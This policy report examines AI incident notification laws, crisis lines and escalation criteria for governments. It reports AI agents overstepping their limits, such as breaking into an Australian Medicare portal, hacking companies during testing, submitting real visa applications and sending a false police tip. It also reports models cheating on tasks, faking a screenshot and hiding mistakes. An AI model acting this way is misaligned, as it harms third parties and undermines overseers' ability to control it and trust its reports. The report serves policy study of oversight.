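# Low-cost AI risk-reduction measures that can be prepared before a crisis

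## What makes a measure cheap and ready to adopt

Low-cost AI risk-reduction measures are arrangements for AI companies and governments to tell each other about AI accidents, reach each other in an emergency, or state publicly how they will use the technology. They do not limit what anyone may build. The main candidates are notification from companies to governments, shared incident records, crisis lines between states, and declarations on AI in military command.

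The case for preparing measures early is that crises speed up mechanisms that already exist but rarely create new ones, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI. The paper, published by the London policy institute Chatham House, therefore advises governments to keep "off-the-shelf" agreements in reserve. It offers as a model an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A full US-led draft on HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, was ready for years before governments took it up. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about crises that people handled well, in which they had no time to think and used the plans they already had.

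### Basic terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes harm or nearly does. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and share prices reportedly dipped. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) cites the case from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on journalism.

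A notification is a message sent promptly to tell a government, or another state, that a particular incident has happened. Companies that sign the European Union's AI Code of Practice commit to sending one within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident, depending on its severity. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that tracks company safety practice, signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

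*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes notification from two related activities that people often confuse with it. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the paper's scheme, notification is a one-way report from a company to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Information sharing is continuous and runs in all directions. Incident response is the work of containing the damage, and receiving reports does not give a government the capacity to act on them.

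A crisis line, or hotline, is a standing direct link between two governments for emergencies. The best-known example is the line that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963 and used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Puscas recounts that history in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The study has the same title as the earlier workshop proceedings.

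A declaration is a public political statement of how a state will behave. It has no legal force and involves no inspection. One example is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists it among the state-led initiatives on military AI.

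Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for steps states take to reduce misunderstanding without limiting their weapons or technology, including crisis lines, declarations and notices between states. The classic example is advance notice of a large military exercise. In 1975, 35 states agreed at Helsinki to exchange such notices voluntarily, so that a neighbour would not mistake manoeuvres for an attack.

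### Where the candidates came from

Three bodies applied this Cold War idea to AI, and each changed it. The first was the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, offers thirteen possible measures for armed forces to discuss, without endorsing any. Four are general: promoting norms, talks between academics, talks between militaries, and a code of conduct. Seven deal with unreliable or autonomous systems, including common testing standards, shared civilian research on safety, visible markings on autonomous vehicles, and areas closed to those vehicles. The last two concern nuclear weapons, and would keep humans in control of every launch decision and crews aboard the submarines and aircraft that carry the weapons.

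The most developed of the thirteen is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which borrows from a 1972 US–Soviet accord on dangerous manoeuvres at sea. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet, and might include a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre point out that states could check whether others follow these rules, because they can see what a drone does even though they cannot inspect its code.

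Companies had little place in that scheme. They entered it in 2023, when OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face helped to write up the results. The participants settled on seven measures:

- crisis hotlines;
- incident sharing;
- model, transparency and system cards, which are documents that set out a system's intended uses, limits and test results;
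- content provenance and watermarks, which help people to recognise AI-made material;
- collaborative red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave;
- table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency;
- sharing of datasets and evaluations.

Shoker and colleagues argue that either companies or governments can carry out the measures, because private firms build most of these models. But the participants could not say which model behaviours would count as an incident, or what would get anyone to report one accurately while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

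In May 2024, UNIDIR gathered government delegates from all the UN's regional groups and had them score ten suggested measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. Some measures had two versions, which the delegates scored separately. The results below come from Puscas.

| Suggested measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
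| Regular talks between militaries on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles for high-risk uses, for example in a joint declaration | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| A new international mechanism for exchanges on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| A UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates most favoured measures they could take alone. They expected more from agreed principles on dangerous uses, which would constrain them slightly, and they least favoured new institutions. The differences in scores are small and the sample was a selected group of states, so the scores are a rough guide at best. The ten measures did not include a crisis line, although delegates raised incident reporting and some way of signalling unexpected system behaviour in discussion.

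Progress at the UN since then has been slow. In June 2025 the secretary-general encouraged states to consider confidence-building measures suited to AI, and states named such measures among eleven priorities for future talks. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI, with the United States and Russia voting against. Bruun and colleagues describe many of the year's conversations as still exploratory, focused on terminology and identifying concerns.

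### Low cost

For a hurried agreement, a measure is low-cost if it does not limit what a state or company may build, requires no inspectors, needs little money, and can begin without a new treaty.

Many familiar proposals do not meet these conditions. Diplomats have sometimes applied the term "confidence-building" to real constraints, such as the limits European states set in 1999 on the number of very large military exercises. The CNAS proposal to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed submarines and bombers also fails the first condition, even though Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed such a craft, and Russia was reportedly developing one. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions is much easier to make, at least for a state that already does so.

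Rivals accept low-cost measures first because these measures don't require them to give up any advantage. Shoker and colleagues note that states dislike agreements that expose their capabilities, and are even less willing to limit those capabilities without a guarantee that adversaries will do the same. But all states want to avoid an unintended war, and they can drop a voluntary measure that turns out badly.

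Low-cost measures have drawbacks. A promise that costs nothing may be cheap talk, a message its sender could send just as easily if it were false, whereas a costly signal would be too expensive for a sender with other intentions. Low-cost measures also still need some money. According to the workshop participants, incident sharing needs funds, a third party everyone trusts, and enough staff to take in reports and check their quality.

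The Biological Weapons Convention shows that countries may neglect a measure even when it is cheap. Its members agreed to exchange forms on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Puscas finds that submissions have been few and inconsistent, partly because some governments lack trained staff but more because many are unwilling. Some forms also contain mistakes, which an agency can make without meaning to deceive if it is short of time or poorly coordinated with other agencies. These mistakes can raise the suspicion that the exchange was meant to remove.

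### Readiness

A cheap measure may still be months away from working. It is ready when six things are in place.

1. The parties have an agreed text. A UN expert group on outer space proposed a useful test for one in 2013: the text should make clear who does what, why, when and how, and who can confirm that they did it.
2. Each party has a point of contact, a named office that must send, receive and answer messages at any hour. In UN talks on cybersecurity, states have gone further and considered naming separate contacts at technical, policy and diplomatic level.
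3. The people who hold the information have legal authority to share it. The Frontier Model Forum had to build legal arrangements that protect intellectual property and satisfy competition law before its members could exchange warnings under their agreement of March 2025.
4. The equipment works. The 1963 hotline had two circuits, one by wire and one by radio.
5. There is a trigger, the condition that, once met, requires or invites a notification. If it is too broad, the Forum warns, trivial reports will bury the serious ones. If it is vague, each company will read it differently.
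6. The people involved have rehearsed. States have held table-top exercises to practise using the UN's directory of cyber contacts, which tests whether anyone answers.

A government can do much of this preparation alone and without publicity. It can name the responsible office, remove legal obstacles and run a drill before any other state has agreed to anything. It does have to agree on the text and the trigger with the other side.

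Summits tend to produce an agreement in principle and leave the practical details for later. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the one sentence each government devoted to the channel. Neither sentence names an office, a trigger or an opening date, or mentions equipment, legal authority or a drill.

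### From the company to another state

Several parties have to pass on news of an AI incident before it can help a government in another country. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, is testing a new model, and the model breaks into a foreign electricity supplier's network.

Someone at the company must notice a problem and then speak up, which people may not do even when lives are at stake. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians, after the ship's Aegis combat system misidentified the plane as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged it to be civilian, but Shoker and colleagues recount that he thought the Aegis system more reliable than his own judgement and kept his assessment to himself.

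Next, the company tells its own government. None of the three lists includes this as a separate step, because they focus mainly on dealings between states. The step still matters because a government can't warn anyone about an intrusion it hasn't heard of.

Other developers and agencies then need to learn what went wrong, since their own models may be capable of the same thing. A shared incident record collects incident reports so that several companies, agencies or countries can learn from them.

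Finally, the government tells the state where the damage occurred. Until then, officials there see only an attack from a rival's territory and have to guess whether anyone ordered it. CNAS describes the same difficulty in military terms, where a country's leaders cannot tell a deliberate signal from an accident when an autonomous system fires on their forces. A crisis line gives officials someone to ask. A declaration differs because a state makes it long before the incident, and it can help only if officials in the damaged state believe it.

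## Notification from AI companies to governments

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known for a month by then, and that it told the government by emailing a general public inbox. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

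The dates also imply that nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion for a month or more. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the month of silence that followed. Delays can occur at every stage between the person who notices something odd and the official who can act on it, and the new reporting laws address some stages much better than others.

### Noticing the incident

Developers have often not been the first to learn of incidents involving their own models, even though they hold the logs of what those models did. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, lists independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators among those who brought recent cases to light. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in some cases developers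 disclosed an incident only after outside researchers had found it. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

In a smaller case, much of the delay came before the company knew there was anything to report. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay. Even a requirement to report within 24 hours after detection would have shortened it by only a few days.

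Reporting laws can't make a company notice a problem, but they can give other people a way to report it. California and New York both provide for reports from the public, and California also has a route for certain employees of the developers.

The White House has tried to improve detection by securing pledges from AI companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to form internal teams to monitor model safety, and to hire external auditors, by 31 December 2026. They have also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Still, an effective monitoring team would shorten the time a company takes to detect a problem, which reporting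 deadlines do not affect.

### Deciding to report

Once someone notices a problem, the company decides whether to tell the government, with no outsider involved. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting model behaviour that it considers unexpected or concerning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). It published six more incidents at the same time, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. This is more than OpenAI had offered before, but the company still judges what is concerning.

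When a statute's deadline starts can affect the decision to notify. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, the law's term for the narrow class of events it covers. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident happened or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. New York's wording is better for an emergency because a company cannot gain time by continuing to investigate. In the Australian case, OpenAI waited to complete its internal inquiry, and it has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead.

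Under US securities rules, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding for itself that the incident matters to investors, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. The time between an incident and its disclosure therefore also depends on how long the company takes to decide.

### Recipients, deadlines and penalties

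Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the office's confidential online portal for these reports. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later. A competent person could write one in an afternoon, so it is hard to argue that a first notice must wait for a full investigation.

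New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports will go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), which opened its portal on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains the statute section by section and is the source for the New York entries below. Illinois followed with SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta note that it has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law and essentially the same definition of an incident as California's.

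| Law | In force | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum fine | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | Exempt from public-records law |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | DIGIT | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Exempt from public-records law |
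| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Authorities must keep reports confidential |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, since August 2025 | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | None of its own | As under the Act |

The 24-hour reports matter most in a crisis, and neither state requires them to go to the office in the table. A developer must instead notify an authority suited to the incident, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This makes sense for a threat to one building, but if a model were interfering with hospitals in several states, the developer would have to spend part of the 24 hours working out whom to call. A company can draw up a list of phone numbers beforehand at almost no cost.

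The binding European rule sets no specific deadline for reporting, but the Code does. It gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadline is shorter for infrastructure than for a death because a disruption can spread while officials wait. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Code and the European Commission's guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but they are the most authoritative interpretation available short of a court ruling. The Commission has said that it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, so a company that signed it has good reason to meet the deadlines.

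The American fines are small for the companies concerned. New York's apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over that threshold. Smaller frontier developers in New York must also report, but the Act does not fine them for failing to, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The European maximum is much higher, and the AI Office has shown some willingness to use its powers. When OpenAI notified the Office that agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California officials said the same incident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

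These laws had compelled very little reporting by the end of November 2026. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the American states' definition. The offices, forms and fines exist, but they have so far not captured the agents' actual misconduct.

### What the receiving office may do

Cal OES must review each report from a developer but has few duties after that. The office or the state's attorney general may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

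That list includes no foreign governments or other AI developers. If the victim were a foreign electricity supplier, Cal OES could tell the US federal government but would not be required to, and federal officials would then have to decide whether to warn the country concerned. The EU's arrangement is slightly better, at least among its own members, because reports can also go to national authorities.

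From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must do the same from 2028. Other developers may learn something from these reports, but nobody could use them in an emergency.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes the law's aim as producing more evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The standard reporting deadline of fifteen days is sensible for collecting evidence but close to useless for warning governments of an emergency. Governments that copy the law for use in a crisis should keep its short reporting form and confidential portal but set a shorter deadline.

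### Reports that no statute required

The best recent example of fast notification was not made under any of these laws. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* was published on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

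The two companies told the US government about the discovery before they made it public. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. The US also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026).

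Governments should not expect the same after an accident. In this case nothing had gone wrong, there was no victim, and the companies had an impressive discovery to report. The finding also concerned a subject on which American and British agencies have worked together for decades. OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach, which was embarrassing and had a foreign government as its victim. Australia belongs to the same intelligence-sharing alliance as Britain, so OpenAI could in principle have notified it through Washington. Australia could also fix part of the problem alone by publishing an address for such reports and having someone monitor it overnight.

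Anthropic's visa applications fall somewhere between the two. The company had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. According to Hoefer, Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The company disclosed it publicly in October, along with other unintended actions by its models. The episode was awkward for Anthropic, but the company knew whom to notify because the affected government was its own.

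### The federal process in the United States

Although the visa applications did no damage, they led the White House to demand more from developers. In October, its AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

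Merken and Scarcella found in September that no single federal law was aimed at AI developers. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a rule for the company's sector. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

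Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June 2026. The bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would then have to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would decide which models the duty covers and, after consulting developers and other experts, set the thresholds. If Congress passed the bill the week after a disaster, the department would therefore still have to define what companies must report.

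The White House's AI task force, meanwhile, held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, is responsible for building the task force's reporting system, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

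Little progress since then has been visible from outside. An administration spokesperson cited by Reuters said that Michael spoke about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents when the task force met on 12 November. The dates that the six companies accepted in early December are for monitoring, audits and internal controls. None of these announcements specifies a reporting form, a deadline in hours or an office that must respond. Voluntary guidance that NIST, the US standards institute, published in October with two security agencies offers channels for sharing incidents and near misses with them. A developer with a runaway model in December 2026 would know that the White House wants to be told immediately, but would have to decide for itself how to report the problem.

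It is also unclear what would happen to a company that did not notify the government. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. President Trump has called the accord that AI executives signed in September "morally binding". Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. That threat might deter open defiance, but the government seems unlikely to restrict a leading company's exports because a report arrived three weeks late.

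California's statute contains a possible remedy. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or even a guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if it is intended to deal with catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard and then fails to do so violates California law. Once Michael's office publishes a strict enough standard, the state could impose legal penalties for violating it, at least on companies that opt in, without action by Congress.

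### Why companies hold back

Liability is the companies' most serious concern. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Thierer, a critic of disclosure mandates, also raises the prospect of litigation and adds that mandates can backfire and produce little useful information.

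A representative of the Future Society, a non-profit, replies in the same article that a properly designed system lowers the risk, because companies in court must show that they acted reasonably, and a prompt report is some evidence of that. Staying silent is also risky, as Merken and Scarcella point out, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents its systems' safety by concealing known weaknesses. The main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an AI system acted by itself, so Fischer and Presta judge that companies are mostly not responsible for such intrusions at present.

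Fear of liability is a stronger objection to a full account of causes than to a first notice. The four items California asks for show when a company knew about an incident, which could help a plaintiff, but they don't include engineers' messages or an analysis of which safeguard failed. Governments could collect the short notice immediately and negotiate legal protection for the full account later.

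GovAI recommends piloting a safe harbour, a promise that authorities will not use information volunteered in good faith against the company that supplied it. The federal government has begun to offer something similar. In November the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cyber vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). A memo dated 7 December then told agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging such reports and to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting creates. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report (Stan, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, 2026).

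But the safe harbour is offered to companies that face cyberattacks. It plainly covers a hospital that an AI agent breaks into, but it may not cover the agent's developer. The administration has been less generous to developers. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the government would not act as a "liability shield" for them. If the White House wants early reports from developers, it will have to say whether the safe harbour covers them.

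The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded companies that gave threat data to the government, but its protections have become unreliable. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned clients in September that the protections would expire at the end of that month unless Congress acted, and that their expiry could change the risk of disclosing. Reuters put the expiry in December, while according to Stan the protections had already lapsed in January. A company lawyer who cannot tell whether the protections are in force will probably advise waiting to disclose.

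Companies also worry about leaks, since a report may describe a weakness that nobody has yet fixed. California and New York exempt these reports from their public-records laws, which removes the easiest way for a competitor or journalist to obtain them. The exemption does not prevent theft from the agency, and every office that receives a copy adds to that risk. A first notice can reduce the danger by leaving out technical detail. The cryptography announcement showed that a company can publicly convey how serious a problem is without revealing the method.

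Overlapping reporting duties are a nuisance but a smaller obstacle. One intrusion could require a company to report to California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and securities regulators, as well as under all 50 states' data-breach laws. The task force has called for clearer and less duplicative requirements. Until then, a company can prepare one short notice and send it to every recipient by the strictest deadline. A notice sent within New York's 72-hour limit would reach California 12 days before its deadline.

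Too broad a duty to notify might discourage companies from cooperating voluntarily, as they do now. Lawyers at the firm Wiley suggest in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the US Defense Department if the proposal subjects those models to broad reporting of vulnerabilities. Thierer would limit any duty to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. GovAI wants the duty to cover near misses and events during training, testing and internal use, which would include most of the 2026 incidents that current laws did not cover.

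## Deciding which incidents trigger a report

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach because it did not fit the law's description of a reportable incident.

A reporting channel needs a description of the incidents that trigger a report. Without one, someone at the company has to decide, while the facts are still unclear, whether an event is worth reporting to a government. Someone who fears a lawsuit will usually wait, and no report is sent. The planned US–China channel has no published trigger, so it could have this problem.

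Requiring a report of every incident doesn't work either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model faked a screenshot of an app it was supposed to update. If every such attempt required a report, the receiving office would have little time for anything else. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, specialists had no consensus on what counts as an AI incident.

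### The definitions in California and Europe

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois define the term the same way. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report a "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes.

| Law | What it covers | Must harm have occurred? |
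|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 | A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes: mass casualties or very large property damage |
| SB 53 | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 | A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |
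| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes: serious and irreversible |
| EU AI Act | Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | No further harm beyond the breach |
| EU AI Act | Damage to property or the environment | Yes: serious |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

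Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is hurt. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and it requires the company to judge both whether its model was deceitful and whether catastrophe has become more likely. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would not have to tell California. Section 1107 of the California Labor Code, which concerns employees who handle these risks, has a slightly wider definition that includes a theft of weights that damages property, but that definition does not govern what the company must report.

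The European definition has a lower bar, since one death is enough, but it too mostly depends on harm. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on the term, but it doesn't cover general-purpose models. The voluntary Code of Practice is more useful to developers of those models. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, and calls for a report when a company thinks it reasonably likely that its model was the cause. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier to report doubtful cases.

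### Eight questions for any country

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to write a test that any country could use, mainly to decide when an incident should involve other governments. The researchers, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, compared SB 53 and the EU rules with emergency arrangements in fields such as health, finance, nuclear safety and aviation. They started with 27 possible considerations and kept those that affected the decision, had a precedent elsewhere, and could be assessed with the information available early on.

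The result is a flowchart with three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising other countries, "alert" means sharing information or offering help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An assessor asks eight questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause? The assessor also records how confident the answer is. If the evidence is weak, the incident stays under review while someone investigates.
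2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military systems, but Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.
3. Does the incident require immediate escalation? It does if a model has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also does if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
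4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor looks for others with the same root cause: within about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. Related incidents then receive a combined score for harm.
5. Has it caused severe harm? The assessor checks ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and escalates if any reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
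6. Does its spread across borders require international help? Confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate. Some milder cases of spread lead to an alert.
7. Is any of the damage permanent, with consequences for other countries? If so, the assessor escalates.
8. Was it a near miss? The assessor issues an alert if the harm would have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

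The triggers for immediate escalation follow a precedent in the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks. Governments must always notify the WHO of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours, even if they have not confirmed the cause.

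A list of reportable diseases works because officials can recognise smallpox without estimating how many people it will kill. Theft of model weights also suits a list, since a company can know the weights were stolen without knowing what the thief will do with them. Loss of control suits a list less well, because no laboratory test can detect it and two engineers watching the same agent might disagree about whether they could still stop it.

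The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, provides the precedent for combining incidents. A failure counts as major if it affects a critical service and passes thresholds such as more than 100,000 clients or 10% of all clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, an impact in two or more member states, or a cost above €100,000. Firms must also add together failures that share a root cause over a rolling six months. If the same software fault caused five failures in that period, each affecting 25,000 different clients, together they would pass the 100,000-client threshold.

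An AI developer often cannot count the people its model has harmed the way a bank can count its clients. A developer also cannot see that a rival's model has begun to behave in the same way as its own. Gomez and colleagues conclude that only a central body with reports from several companies could find such patterns.

### The ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues then applied the questions to ten real incidents. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

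| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, including minors, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users, including about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who showed risk factors | Escalate |
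| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated material | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of websites planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
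| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

These outcomes are a few researchers' judgements about a small set of cases, which they chose partly for their difficulty. There are no established correct answers to compare them with, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might decide differently. The results can't show what share of AI incidents needs an international response.

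The write-up shows how much depends on judgement. Gomez and colleagues write in one passage that the Grok images escalated because their combined harm was severe, and in another that the images did not reach the severe level in any category and escalated because they had crossed borders. They also propose no exclusions for military systems, but they discard the Israeli case as military. They thought it would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten.

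The flowchart worked best on distinct events in which AI had an identifiable role, such as the spying campaign. That is encouraging for its use in a crisis, because the likely emergencies are of this kind: a stolen model, an attack or a runaway agent. Its harm scale was least useful for psychological damage, because the higher levels are calibrated to more tangible losses.

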